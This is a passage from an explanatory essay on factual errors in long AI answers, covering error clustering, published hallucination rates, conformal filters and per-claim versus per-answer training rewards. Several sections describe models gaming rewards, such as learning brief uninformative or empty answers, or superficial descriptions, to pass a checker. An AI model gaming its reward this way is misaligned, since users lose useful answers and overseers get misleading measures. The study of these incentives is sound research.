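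In this example no error causes another, and the errors cluster only because some subjects are harder. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* offers indirect evidence that this happens. The Llama model's average confidence had a rank correlation with the share of true claims of 0.80 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact. The biography result would be surprising if all the people were equally hard to write about and some biographies had more errors only by chance.

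One error in an answer can also lead to more. The best evidence is the experiment by Amit and colleagues, in which mistakes inserted into an answer made the rest of it less accurate, but that experiment used strands of DNA rather than prose. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied prose and computer code, though it did not count false claims. Models continued the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program, and the researchers measured entropy, which is roughly how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words. Entropy rises as models continue from their own text, even though their predictions on human text stay about equally good from start to finish.

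Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model of derailment. A language model occasionally writes something it rarely saw in training. It then has to continue from unfamiliar material, which makes further oddities more likely. Larger models were only slightly better at avoiding this in prose. At the rate the theory predicts for stories, cutting the problem to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. In code, larger models improved faster.

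This is weak evidence about false claims in a chatbot's answers, because a text can become less predictable without becoming less true. The main results also concern base models, which have not had the further training that makes a model a chatbot. That training lowered entropy, and lowered it too far in the largest models.

Even without derailment, longer answers are less likely to be flawless. If errors are independent, a 40-claim biography needs 99.7 per cent accuracy per claim to have a 90 per cent chance of being flawless, and a 400-claim book needs 99.97 per cent. At a given average accuracy, clustered errors leave more answers flawless than independent errors would. But if errors cluster because one leads to another, longer answers will also be less accurate per claim, which lowers their chance of being flawless.

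A simple measure of clustering is the average number of errors in a faulty answer, which is the average number of errors per answer divided by the share of answers with at least one error. When biographies average two errors each, this measure is 2.3 if errors are independent and 4.3 in the example with the 200 poorly sourced biographies.

### What OpenAI's paired figures imply

OpenAI's reports since GPT-5 often give an error rate for claims and another for responses. In the GPT-5 system card, these two rates are not enough for this calculation, because OpenAI counts both minor and major errors among claims but only major errors among responses. The first two columns below come from OpenAI. The other two follow from them and from the average number of correct claims per response, assuming that the claim rate pools the claims of all responses.

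| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | False claims per response | Possible range for responses with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 0.34 | 5–34% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 0.63 | 12–63% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 1.01 | 21–100% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 1.12 | 22–100% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether errors cluster in a few responses. A low share of responses with a major error could mean that they do, or that most errors are minor. The two rates also rank o3 and GPT-4o differently. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were false, but slightly more of its responses contained a major error. This may be entirely because o3's responses were longer, averaging 7.7 correct claims to GPT-4o's 6.8.

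It isn't always clear whether a published error rate covers all errors or only major ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, with search, 91.2 per cent of GPT-5.1's ChatGPT answers and 93.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's were "without errors", which leaves 8.8 and 6.1 per cent with errors. According to the news site Aigazine, the system card published the same day puts the rate of responses with a *major* error at 8.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. Because the GPT-5.1 figures match, "without errors" may mean "without major errors", though the GPT-5.2 figures differ slightly.

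Aigazine reports that 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were false and 5.8 per cent of its responses contained a major error. If those figures are right, there were at least 0.058 false claims per response, so its responses must have made at least seven claims on average. For GPT-5's thinking model, the reported share of false claims fell from 4.5 per cent in August 2025 to 1.1 per cent in December, while the share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8 to 7.3 per cent. If these figures are also right, the prompts, the grader or the model must have changed, so readers shouldn't treat figures from different system cards as a single trend.

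OpenAI's 2026 comparisons use conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, so the cases are unusually difficult. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's claims were 33 per cent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses 18 per cent less likely to contain any error. The gap has at least two possible explanations. If errors are rare, GPT-5.4's responses may have made about 22 per cent more claims. Alternatively, the responses may have been the same length, but many had several errors, so removing a third of the errors often left at least one. If errors are independent, this second explanation requires about four in five of GPT-5.2's responses to have contained an error.

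For the next model, GPT-5.5, length is at least part of the explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it tended to make more claims per response. Taken literally, the first figure means that at most 81 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims were correct in these conversations. It may instead mean that each claim was 23 per cent less likely to be false. If so, and if errors are rare, GPT-5.5 made about 26 per cent more claims per response. Users would then see responses with errors nearly as often as before, but would learn more from each response.

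### The notice as a forecast

A tester can score the notice under an answer as a forecast if it states a probability. Let q be the stated probability that the answer contains at least one error, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (q − o)². If the notice is in words, such as "This answer may contain mistakes", the tester can ask readers who have seen it how likely they think an error is and use their replies as q. This method borrows from Band and colleagues, who judge a text by the predictions its readers make.

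Before checking any facts, the tester can confirm that q is within the limits that the credences in the claims set on the chance of an error. For the composer's biography, those limits are 0.05 and 1, and only a record of many answers can show which value in that range is right.

The Brier score splits into parts that separate honest numbers from useful ones. Weather forecasters have long used this split. Put all the answers with the same q into one group. In group k, let qₖ be the forecast, oₖ the share of answers that contain an error, and wₖ the group's share of all answers. Let ō be the share of all answers that contain an error. Then

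Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first sum, called reliability, measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies, and is zero for a calibrated notice. The second, called resolution, measures how well the notices separate answers with a high risk of error from answers with a low risk. The last term depends only on how common faulty answers are. The formula holds because the average score within a group is (qₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), and the average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) over the groups is ō(1 − ō) minus the resolution.

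For example, suppose half of a company's answers are short and half are long, and 10 per cent of the short answers and 70 per cent of the long ones contain an error. Overall, 40 per cent contain an error, so the last term is 0.24.

| Probability in the notice | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 87% on every answer | 0.22 | 0 | 0.46 |
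| 10% on short answers, 70% on long ones | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 30% on short answers, 90% on long ones | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A fixed 40 per cent notice is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, since it is the same under every answer. The notices in the last row overstate the risk by 20 points each time, yet they score better than the fixed notice because they give stronger warnings on riskier answers.

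Varying the notice by whether search was on would improve its score only slightly. If half of GPT-5.2's answers used search, a single notice stating the correct average probability would have a Brier score of 0.0823. Using a separate notice for answers without search would lower this by about 1 per cent, to 0.0814. To do much better, the notice would have to depend on the particular answer, for example on its length, its subject and the confidence in its claims.

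### When one slip fails the answer

Scoring an answer by whether it contains any error gives a biography with one wrong date the same score as one that is entirely invented. This is fair for some answers, such as instructions for mixing a drug, where one wrong step can ruin the whole answer. But most readers of a biography would rather have 39 true claims and one false one than no answer.

The score also favours short answers. Suppose a terse model makes ten claims per biography, each with a 0.93 chance of being true, and a fuller model makes 40, each with a 0.98 chance. If errors are independent, 48 per cent of the terse model's biographies are free of errors, compared with 45 per cent of the fuller model's. The terse model scores higher, although it makes a quarter as many claims and each is over three times as likely to be false.

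Checking is harder too, because false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 6 per cent of true claims, independently of one another, it will report an error in 92 per cent of flawless 40-claim biographies. To keep that below 10 per cent, it can reject only about one true claim in 380. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared its grader's verdicts on claims with human verdicts, and they agreed 75 per cent of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. This is reassuring about missed errors, but it doesn't show how often the grader rejects true claims.

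One remedy is to give errors different weights. OpenAI's count of major errors is a simple version, with a weight of 1 for major errors and 0 for minor ones. A finer scale might give the wrong teacher a weight of 1 and the wrong day for a premiere 0.1, and fail an answer when its errors add up to 1 or more. The expected total is the sum of each claim's weight times its chance of being false, whether or not the errors are independent. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the answers, because a tester who has seen them could easily pick weights that suit a favoured model.

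Another option is to correct for length, as OpenAI now does with HealthBench, a test of health answers that tends to reward long ones. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate the effect of length. On the main test, it deducts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the five models listed, at 64.2, and the lowest after the correction, at 50.9. A similar correction to the share of flawless answers would favour longer answers instead. This would make comparisons between models fairer, but readers of a long answer would still see all its errors, so a tester should publish the raw figure as well.

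A tester could deal with length more directly by fixing what the answers must cover. The tester could list ten questions that every biography of the composer must answer and measure how often a model gets all ten right. If the terse and fuller models above both answer them at their usual accuracy, the terse model gets all ten right 48 per cent of the time and the fuller one 82 per cent. The tester would have to count unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. Errors outside the list would also have to count, or a model could invent the rest of the biography without losing any marks.

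OpenAI's system cards already report error rates for both claims and responses, single out major errors and, in the case of HealthBench, adjust scores for length. The new suggestions here are the finer weights, the correction to the share of flawless answers, the fixed list of questions for whole biographies, and scoring the notice by its reliability and resolution. The simplest improvement, also a new suggestion, would be for companies to use one definition of error for claims and responses and to print the average number of claims beside the two rates. Readers could then work out how many errors a faulty answer contains on average.

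## Can a system promise that an answer contains no false claim?

An operator who knows that most of a model's long answers contain an error can delete each answer's least certain claims before users see it, until the rest is probably free of error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the cut-off to guarantee a chosen probability that a filtered answer is free of error. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any model's guesses into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

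### How the filter works

The operator chooses α, the share of answers that may still contain a false claim after filtering. The filter also needs a confidence score for every claim and a set of n calibration answers whose claims somebody has already checked. It then works in three steps:

1. In each calibration answer, find the false claim with the highest score. Deleting everything at or below that score would have removed every false claim from that answer, so this is the answer's cut-off. If the answer has no false claims, its cut-off is 0.
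2. Sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below this cut-off, and join the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose an operator has nine checked biographies and sets α at 0.2. The biographies' cut-offs are 0, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.90. k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the filter uses the eighth cut-off, 0.74. If 17 of the 40 claims in the composer's biography score above 0.74, the filter keeps those and deletes the other 23.

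The composer's biography has a cut-off of its own, though nobody knows it because nobody has checked the claims. The filter succeeds if this unknown cut-off is no higher than 0.74. The guarantee assumes that the ten biographies are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as when someone draws all ten at random from the same stream of requests. The unknown cut-off is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. With probability 8/10 it is among the eight lowest, and in that case it is below 0.74. In general the filter succeeds with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. (This assumes there are no ties, which the filter can break at random.)

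This argument doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, or errors within an answer to be independent. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then delete many more true claims. A 95 per cent guarantee does need at least 19 calibration answers, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the filter has to delete everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4 with 50 requests from each of three sets, and checked the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five further drafts repeated it. On biographies, the filter raised the share of answers with no false claim from 25–30 per cent to about 80 per cent, and kept around half of the claims. Asked about John Estes, for example, GPT-4 had listed four men of that name, and the filter left only a few facts about the blues guitarist.

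### How much each promise deletes

Under this guarantee, at least a fraction 1 − α of filtered answers should contain no false claim. A different kind of guarantee limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain after filtering. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) gives one for models that describe images, and *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives one for medical answers.

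To compare the two guarantees, suppose we know each claim's true probability and errors are independent. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that the best way to meet a target probability of no false claims is then to keep claims in order from most to least certain, stopping before the product of their probabilities falls below the target. The table applies this rule to the even biography (40 claims at 0.95) and the uneven one (36 at 0.99 and four at 0.59).

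| Promise | Claims deleted from the even biography | Claims deleted from the uneven biography |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of no false claim | 36 | 18 |
| 90% chance of no false claim | 38 | 30 |
| 95% chance of no false claim | 39 | 35 |
| Expected share of false claims at most 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected share of false claims at most 2% | 40 | 4 |

To promise a 90 per cent chance that the even biography contains no false claim, a system must delete about 36 true claims along with about two false ones. It can keep all 40 claims if it only has to limit the share of false claims to 5 per cent. It can also keep all 40 while promising a 95 per cent chance of no false claim if the only risk is that the model has confused two composers with the same name, because the claims are then true or false together.

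A limit on the share of false claims is harder to prove. Deleting a claim never adds an error, but it can raise the share of claims that are false. If one claim in ten is false, deleting a true one raises the share from 10 to 11 per cent. The usual proof only works for a measure that never gets worse as the filter gets stricter. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the strictest setting and relax it only while the estimated risk stays within the limit. Atabuzzaman and colleagues add a safety margin because their method tries up to 20,000 cut-offs. With 400 calibration images and a nominal limit of 10 per cent, they can guarantee a limit of 17 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

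Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, object that the original guarantee counts an answer as a failure whether it contains one false claim or many. They guarantee instead that a summary keeps at least a chosen share of the important sentences. This protects readers from omissions, which a promise of no false claims doesn't cover.

In practice, filters have to estimate the probabilities. Noh and colleagues average confidence scores from three language models and calibrate the cut-off for the product on checked answers. They compared their method with two older ones on the same set of biographies. If a 40-claim biography lost claims at the average rates they measured, the deletions would be:

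| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto's filter | Cherian and colleagues' filter (described below) | Noh and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 | 32 | 23 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 35 |

In this test, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept about 2 per cent of claims at the 80 per cent target, compared with about half in their own experiment. The share it keeps evidently depends heavily on the answers and the scores.

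Deleting claims can also spoil the text. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) accepts claim-by-claim filtering for biographies but not for reasoning, where a step depends on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling complete answers on the condition that their claims score high enough. Its answers were more useful than filtered ones at the same target, especially when their claims depended on one another.

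### When the average hides the hard questions

A filter can reach 90 per cent overall by succeeding nearly always on famous composers and much less often on obscure ones. No method can guarantee a useful success rate for every individual question without strong assumptions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) instead guarantee the rate within groups chosen in advance. They grouped thousands of biographies by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones, and it succeeded at about the target rate in every group. But to keep a reasonable amount of text, they had to count a biography with up to three false claims as a success.

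They also showed that an operator can aim to keep at least 70 per cent of the claims and report the guarantee this allows, rather than fix the guarantee and accept whatever claims remain. For a GPT-3.5 answer about the shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee required deleting nearly everything, but a 63 per cent guarantee preserved almost all of it. Across medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50 to 85 per cent and closely matched the actual success rates. A company could print this number under each answer as a blanket disclaimer, with the stated chance of error changing with the question.

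Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured how unevenly a single cut-off performs across eight kinds of subject. They set an 80 per cent target for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The filter succeeded on 88 per cent of answers about films but only 65 per cent of answers about artworks. They then trained a small network to predict from a request's wording how strict the cut-off should be, which brought every category to between 78 and 81 per cent. The new filter didn't keep more text overall, as both filters removed about four in five true claims and left fewer than five claims in the average answer.

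### Empty answers count as successes

An answer with no claims has no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. A program could therefore meet a 95 per cent guarantee without checking any facts, by deleting everything from a random 95 per cent of answers and leaving the rest untouched. More generally, if the guarantee allows a share α of all answers to contain a false claim, and a share v of answers keep at least one claim, up to α/v of those answers may contain a false one. When α is 0.05 and v is 0.1, that is up to half of them.

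*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes reporting how many answers are non-empty, and how many of those contain no false claims. Two other 2026 papers, both by Rehman and Yeh, give these figures for systems that search for evidence before they answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests systems that search up to three times, using what they have found to write the next query. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* tests agents that decide whether to search again. The table shows the results for one OpenAI model from each paper on three sets of questions.

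| System and questions | Empty at 80% target | Empty at 95% target | Claims kept at 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported at 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, repeated search, HotpotQA | 20% | 89% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated search, Natural Questions | 35% | 90% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated search, TriviaQA | 7% | 52% | 31% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent, HotpotQA | 2% | 64% | 24% | 95% |
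| GPT-6 Luna, agent, Natural Questions | 21% | 83% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent, TriviaQA | 2% | 49% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, GPT-4o mini met the 95 per cent target with a success rate of 96.4 per cent, but that counts the 90.3 per cent of answers that were empty. Only 6.1 per cent gave the user at least one claim and no unsupported ones, and the other 3.6 per cent contained an unsupported claim. Those figures imply that 63 per cent of non-empty answers were fully supported. The table gives 72 per cent because it averages over 100 random splits of the data, weighting each split equally. Raising the target from 80 to 95 per cent emptied most of the remaining answers but hardly made the non-empty ones more reliable, since 70 per cent of non-empty answers were already fully supported at the lower target.

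The filter did better with GPT-6 Luna. On the same kind of question, 65 per cent of the model's unfiltered answers were fully supported. At the 95 per cent target, this rose to 89 per cent of the answers that survived filtering, but only 17 per cent survived. The two systems differ in both model and search method, so the table doesn't show which explains the better result.

Part of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time. At a 95 per cent target, k is then 30, so the filter uses the highest of the 30 cut-offs, and a single false claim with a very high score in the calibration set can leave most new answers empty. This also makes the actual guarantee 30/31, or 96.8 per cent, which is stricter than the target. Their scores may also contribute to the loss, because they measure how closely a claim resembles the retrieved passages. A sentence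 that gives the wrong year for the composer's birth resembles the right passage almost as closely as a correct one.

An empty answer is sometimes the best one, for example when no source has information about the composer. But in the agent experiments, Rehman and Yeh selected questions for which Wikipedia contained evidence, so many of the empty answers probably left out something useful.

### When the promise fails

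If new questions differ from the calibration questions, exchangeability no longer holds. Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. At an 80 per cent target, the success rate fell to between 65 and 77 per cent, depending on the group. Giving more weight to the calibration questions that most resembled the new ones raised the rate to between 75 and 84 per cent, but this method requires knowing what the new questions are like.

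Changing the model can also break the guarantee. When Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on GPT-4's claims and used them on a smaller model's answers, success fell below the target in some tests, most clearly in mathematics. Success also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration answers restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. A company that updates its model every few months would need to recalibrate each time.

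The guarantee also depends on the calibration labels being correct. The cut-off may be too low if the checker misses false claims, and too high if it rejects true ones. In both of Rehman and Yeh's studies, the model that wrote the claims also labelled them as supported or unsupported. Their filter therefore guarantees, strictly speaking, that at least 95 per cent of answers contain nothing the model would reject when shown the evidence.

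### Believing the whole answer

Suppose the composer's biographer believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.9, and a filter with a 90 per cent guarantee leaves ten claims. If the biographer knows nothing else about whether they are true, the probability that all ten are true is at least 0.9. The biographer may then believe each claim and all ten together, and shouldn't believe that one of them is false. The preface paradox doesn't arise for this biography, and a notice that it probably contains an error would contradict the guarantee. But the filter achieves this by removing claims, which leaves the very short book that Makinson warned about.

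However, the biographer usually knows more than the 90 per cent figure, which is an average over all questions. This composer is obscure, and the biographer can see that the answer isn't empty. That makes an error more likely, because every empty answer counts as a success. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, knowing that an answer isn't empty is alone enough to lower the chance that it is fully supported from 96 per cent to between 63 and 72 per cent, which is too low for belief at a threshold of 0.9.

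A company could also mark the claims below the cut-off "probably" instead of deleting them. The guarantee would then cover only the unmarked claims.

The paradox returns when the company considers all its answers together. If it filters 1,000 answers with a 95 per cent guarantee, it can expect up to 50 to contain a false claim. A company that believes anything with a probability of at least 0.95 may then believe of each answer that it is entirely true, and also that at least one answer contains an error. If errors in different answers are independent, 59 answers at exactly 0.95 are enough to produce this conflict, just as 59 claims were. To be 95 per cent sure that none of the 1,000 answers contained a false claim, the company would need a guarantee of about 99.995 per cent for each, and calibrating that would take at least 19,000 checked answers.

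## What do models learn when they are rewarded per claim or per answer?

A filter deletes doubtful claims after a model has written them, but training can change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of drafts for the same request, and a program gives each draft a score, called its reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write like the drafts that score above the group's average. How a false claim affects the reward largely determines whether the model learns to omit doubtful claims, mark them as doubtful or state them flatly.

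### What each reward favours

Suppose a true claim earns a reward of 1 − ε and a false one earns −ε, where ε is a fixed penalty on every claim. A claim with probability p of being true then has an expected reward of p − ε, so including it raises the total expected reward when p is above ε. With ε at 0.6, a writer should include all 40 claims of the even biography, which each have a probability of 0.95. In the uneven biography, the writer should include the 36 claims with a probability of 0.99 and leave out the four with a probability of 0.59. Whether errors cluster doesn't affect the expected reward, just as it doesn't affect the expected number of errors.

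Under a per-answer reward, an answer earns 1 if all its claims are true and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability that it contains no errors. Each independent claim multiplies that probability by its own probability of being true. At 0.95 per claim, the expected reward is 0.95 for one claim, 0.60 for ten, and 0.13 for the full biography of 40. An answer with no claims earns 1. Even a claim with a 0.999 probability of being true lowers the expected reward slightly, unless it can be false only when another claim in the answer is also false. If the only risk is a confusion between two composers with the same name, the first claim lowers the expected reward by 0.05 and the other 39 don't lower it further.

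If the reward is instead the share of claims that are true, a new claim raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average. So the writer gains nothing by adding a second claim that is as certain as the first, but can gain by padding the biography with trivial truths, such as "Lyon is in France."

| Reward | Best version of the even biography | Best version of the uneven biography |
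|---|---|---|
| z − 0.6 for each claim | All 40 claims | The 36 strong claims |
| z − 0.97 for each claim | No claims | The 36 strong claims |
| Share of claims that are true | Any number of claims | Any selection of strong claims |
| 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | No claims | No claims |

An all-or-nothing reward could also grow with length. If an answer earned one point per claim when every claim was correct and nothing otherwise, n independent claims, each correct with probability p, would earn npⁿ points on average. When p is 0.95, this average is highest at 19 or 20 claims, so the writer would cut the even biography in half.

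### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the per-claim rule with no penalty for wrong answers, so any guess is worth making. Models behave much as this incentive would suggest, although that doesn't prove it is the cause. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers. They hedged even fewer of their right answers (11.1 per cent), but the hedges barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

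OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target in their instructions and penalise wrong answers accordingly. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses W points. Answering then raises the expected score when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above W/(1 + W), which is Easwaran's threshold for belief with R set to 1. A target of t therefore needs a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 9 points for 0.9 and 19 points for 0.95.

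The per-claim reward is the same rule on a different scale. A true claim gains 1 − ε and a false one loses ε, so ε is the confidence target. When ε is 0.6, a false claim loses 1.5 times as much as a true claim gains. Luo and colleagues derive the same threshold to decide which steps of a model's reasoning should be included in its final answer.

Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer is likely to do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Stating the target avoids this problem, since the same policy is best for every target. The model should answer when its probability of being right is above the target, and otherwise say it doesn't know. A user could then set a lower target for a dinner conversation than for a memorial plaque.

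*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compares ways of training models to use explicit confidence targets. One existing method, ERT, samples a target during training and penalizes errors by the matching amount. A model rewarded with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't learn to distinguish between targets, because its reward never depends on them.

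In a long answer, the penalty has to apply to each claim. If a tester set a target of 0.5 for the whole answer and counted any error as a failure, a writer whose claims are independent and each have a 0.95 probability of being correct should write no more than 13 of them.

### Rewarding only answers with no detected error

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with an all-or-nothing reward they call Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). They collected real chatbot requests that called for facts and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a checker (Qwen3-32B) compared each answer with the most relevant passages from those pages. The answer earned 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

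This is more lenient than requiring support for every claim, because the checker doesn't penalize a false claim that the pages don't mention. If the checker catches half of all false claims, the even biography earns its reward 36 per cent of the time instead of 13. The checker may catch far fewer false claims about an obscure composer.

The table compares Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore.

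| Qwen3-8B | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims, WildHallu | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| False claims, average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Average score on ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR's lead in accuracy comes almost entirely from the biographies. It has a clearer advantage on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost nearly a quarter of its score. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model tended to write superficial, high-level descriptions, which are easy to get right.

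The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The model wrote about 16 fewer false claims and 0.2 fewer true ones. If it had deleted claims at random, it would have lost nearly five true ones. Deletion alone seems unlikely to separate true claims from false ones this well, since the best estimates of confidence in single claims have an AUROC of only about 0.8. Some of the correct claims in the new biographies are probably different from the old ones, and may be easier.

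The small rise on the ten general tests also needs careful interpretation, because several of them test mathematics or programming, which training on factual requests is unlikely to affect. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10 per cent, so the method partly guarantees that quality holds up, though this rule evidently didn't protect the VeriScore model. On the smaller model, the average fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

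On short questions, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. After training, Qwen3-8B gave that answer to 55 per cent of the questions in PopQA, which covers little-known subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 per cent. When it had to guess, it was right about as often as before, so it had learned when to abstain without losing knowledge.

### Why the model does not fall silent

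If saying nothing always earns 1, the model might be expected to stop making claims altogether. What holds it back is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training maximises

expected reward − β × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the trained model's answers have moved from the original ones. The policy that maximises this gives each answer a probability proportional to

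original probability × e^(reward/β).

When the reward is 0 or 1, the probabilities of all passing answers grow by the same factor, so their relative frequencies stay the same. Training therefore does not favor an empty answer over a flawless biography. If β is small, the ideal result is very nearly the original model restricted to passing answers.

For example, suppose the original model writes 40 claims about a composer 90 per cent of the time, ten claims 9.9 per cent of the time and an empty answer 0.1 per cent of the time. If each claim independently has a 0.95 chance of being true and the checker is perfect, the ideal trained model writes 40 claims 66 per cent of the time, ten claims 34 per cent of the time and an empty answer 0.6 per cent of the time. It writes short answers more often because they are more likely to pass, but it still almost never gives an empty one.

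Training doesn't always produce this ideal model. In the example, the ideal model drifts by 1.7 and a model that always gives an empty answer drifts by 6.9, but both earn a reward of 1. With β at 0.001, the penalty separates them by only about 0.005 points, which noise in training could easily hide. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they varied β. At 0.001, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers, while at 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The right value seems to depend on the model, since their main run of Qwen3-8B used 0.001.

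*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a stricter reward pushed models more strongly towards saying less. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if the judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it. The study measured coverage with a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should include.

| Model and reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
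|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed reward | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all-or-nothing | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mixed reward | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and its coverage fell by more than half. Qwen3-4B also became worse at creative writing, where support for factual claims matters little. The mixed reward gives half its weight to full support, four-tenths to coverage and a tenth to relevance, so an answer with one unsupported sentence can still receive some reward. Training with it recovered the coverage but lost much of the gain in accuracy.

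The all-or-nothing term in the mixed reward does little to discourage further errors in an answer that probably already contains one. Suppose the checklist has ten required points, and the judge credits a point even if the claim that covers it is wrong. Covering one more point then adds 0.032 to the reward. If the rest of the answer has a 0.60 chance of being flawless, the new claim is worth adding only if its probability of being correct is above about 0.89. If the rest has only a 0.13 chance of being flawless, a probability of 0.5 is enough.

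### Rewarding claims one at a time

The main test of the per-claim reward is CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*. The model reasons about a question and then lists its claims with a confidence for each. Training on Llama 3.1 8B went through three stages:

1. The model learned the format from examples, and reinforcement learning taught it to write claims that were relevant and checkable.
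2. It learned to prefer a list with corrected confidences over a list of the same claims with the original confidences.
3. It earned z − 0.6 for each claim, or −1 in total if the list was malformed or off the point. This reward did not act on the words and numbers expressing confidence, so it couldn't undo the second stage.

When the trained model answers a question, the system drops claims with confidence below 0.8, writes the rest as prose and prints the confidence beside each one. A claim at 0.7 is therefore worth writing during training, but the reader never sees it.

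With CURE, accuracy rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent on LongFact and from 45.7 to 65.9 per cent on biographies. On FactBench it reached 84.4 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for a model trained on a reward for precision, detail and relevance. The comparison isn't quite even, because VeriScore split the other models' answers into claims while CURE supplied its own list, and the way an answer is split affects its score.

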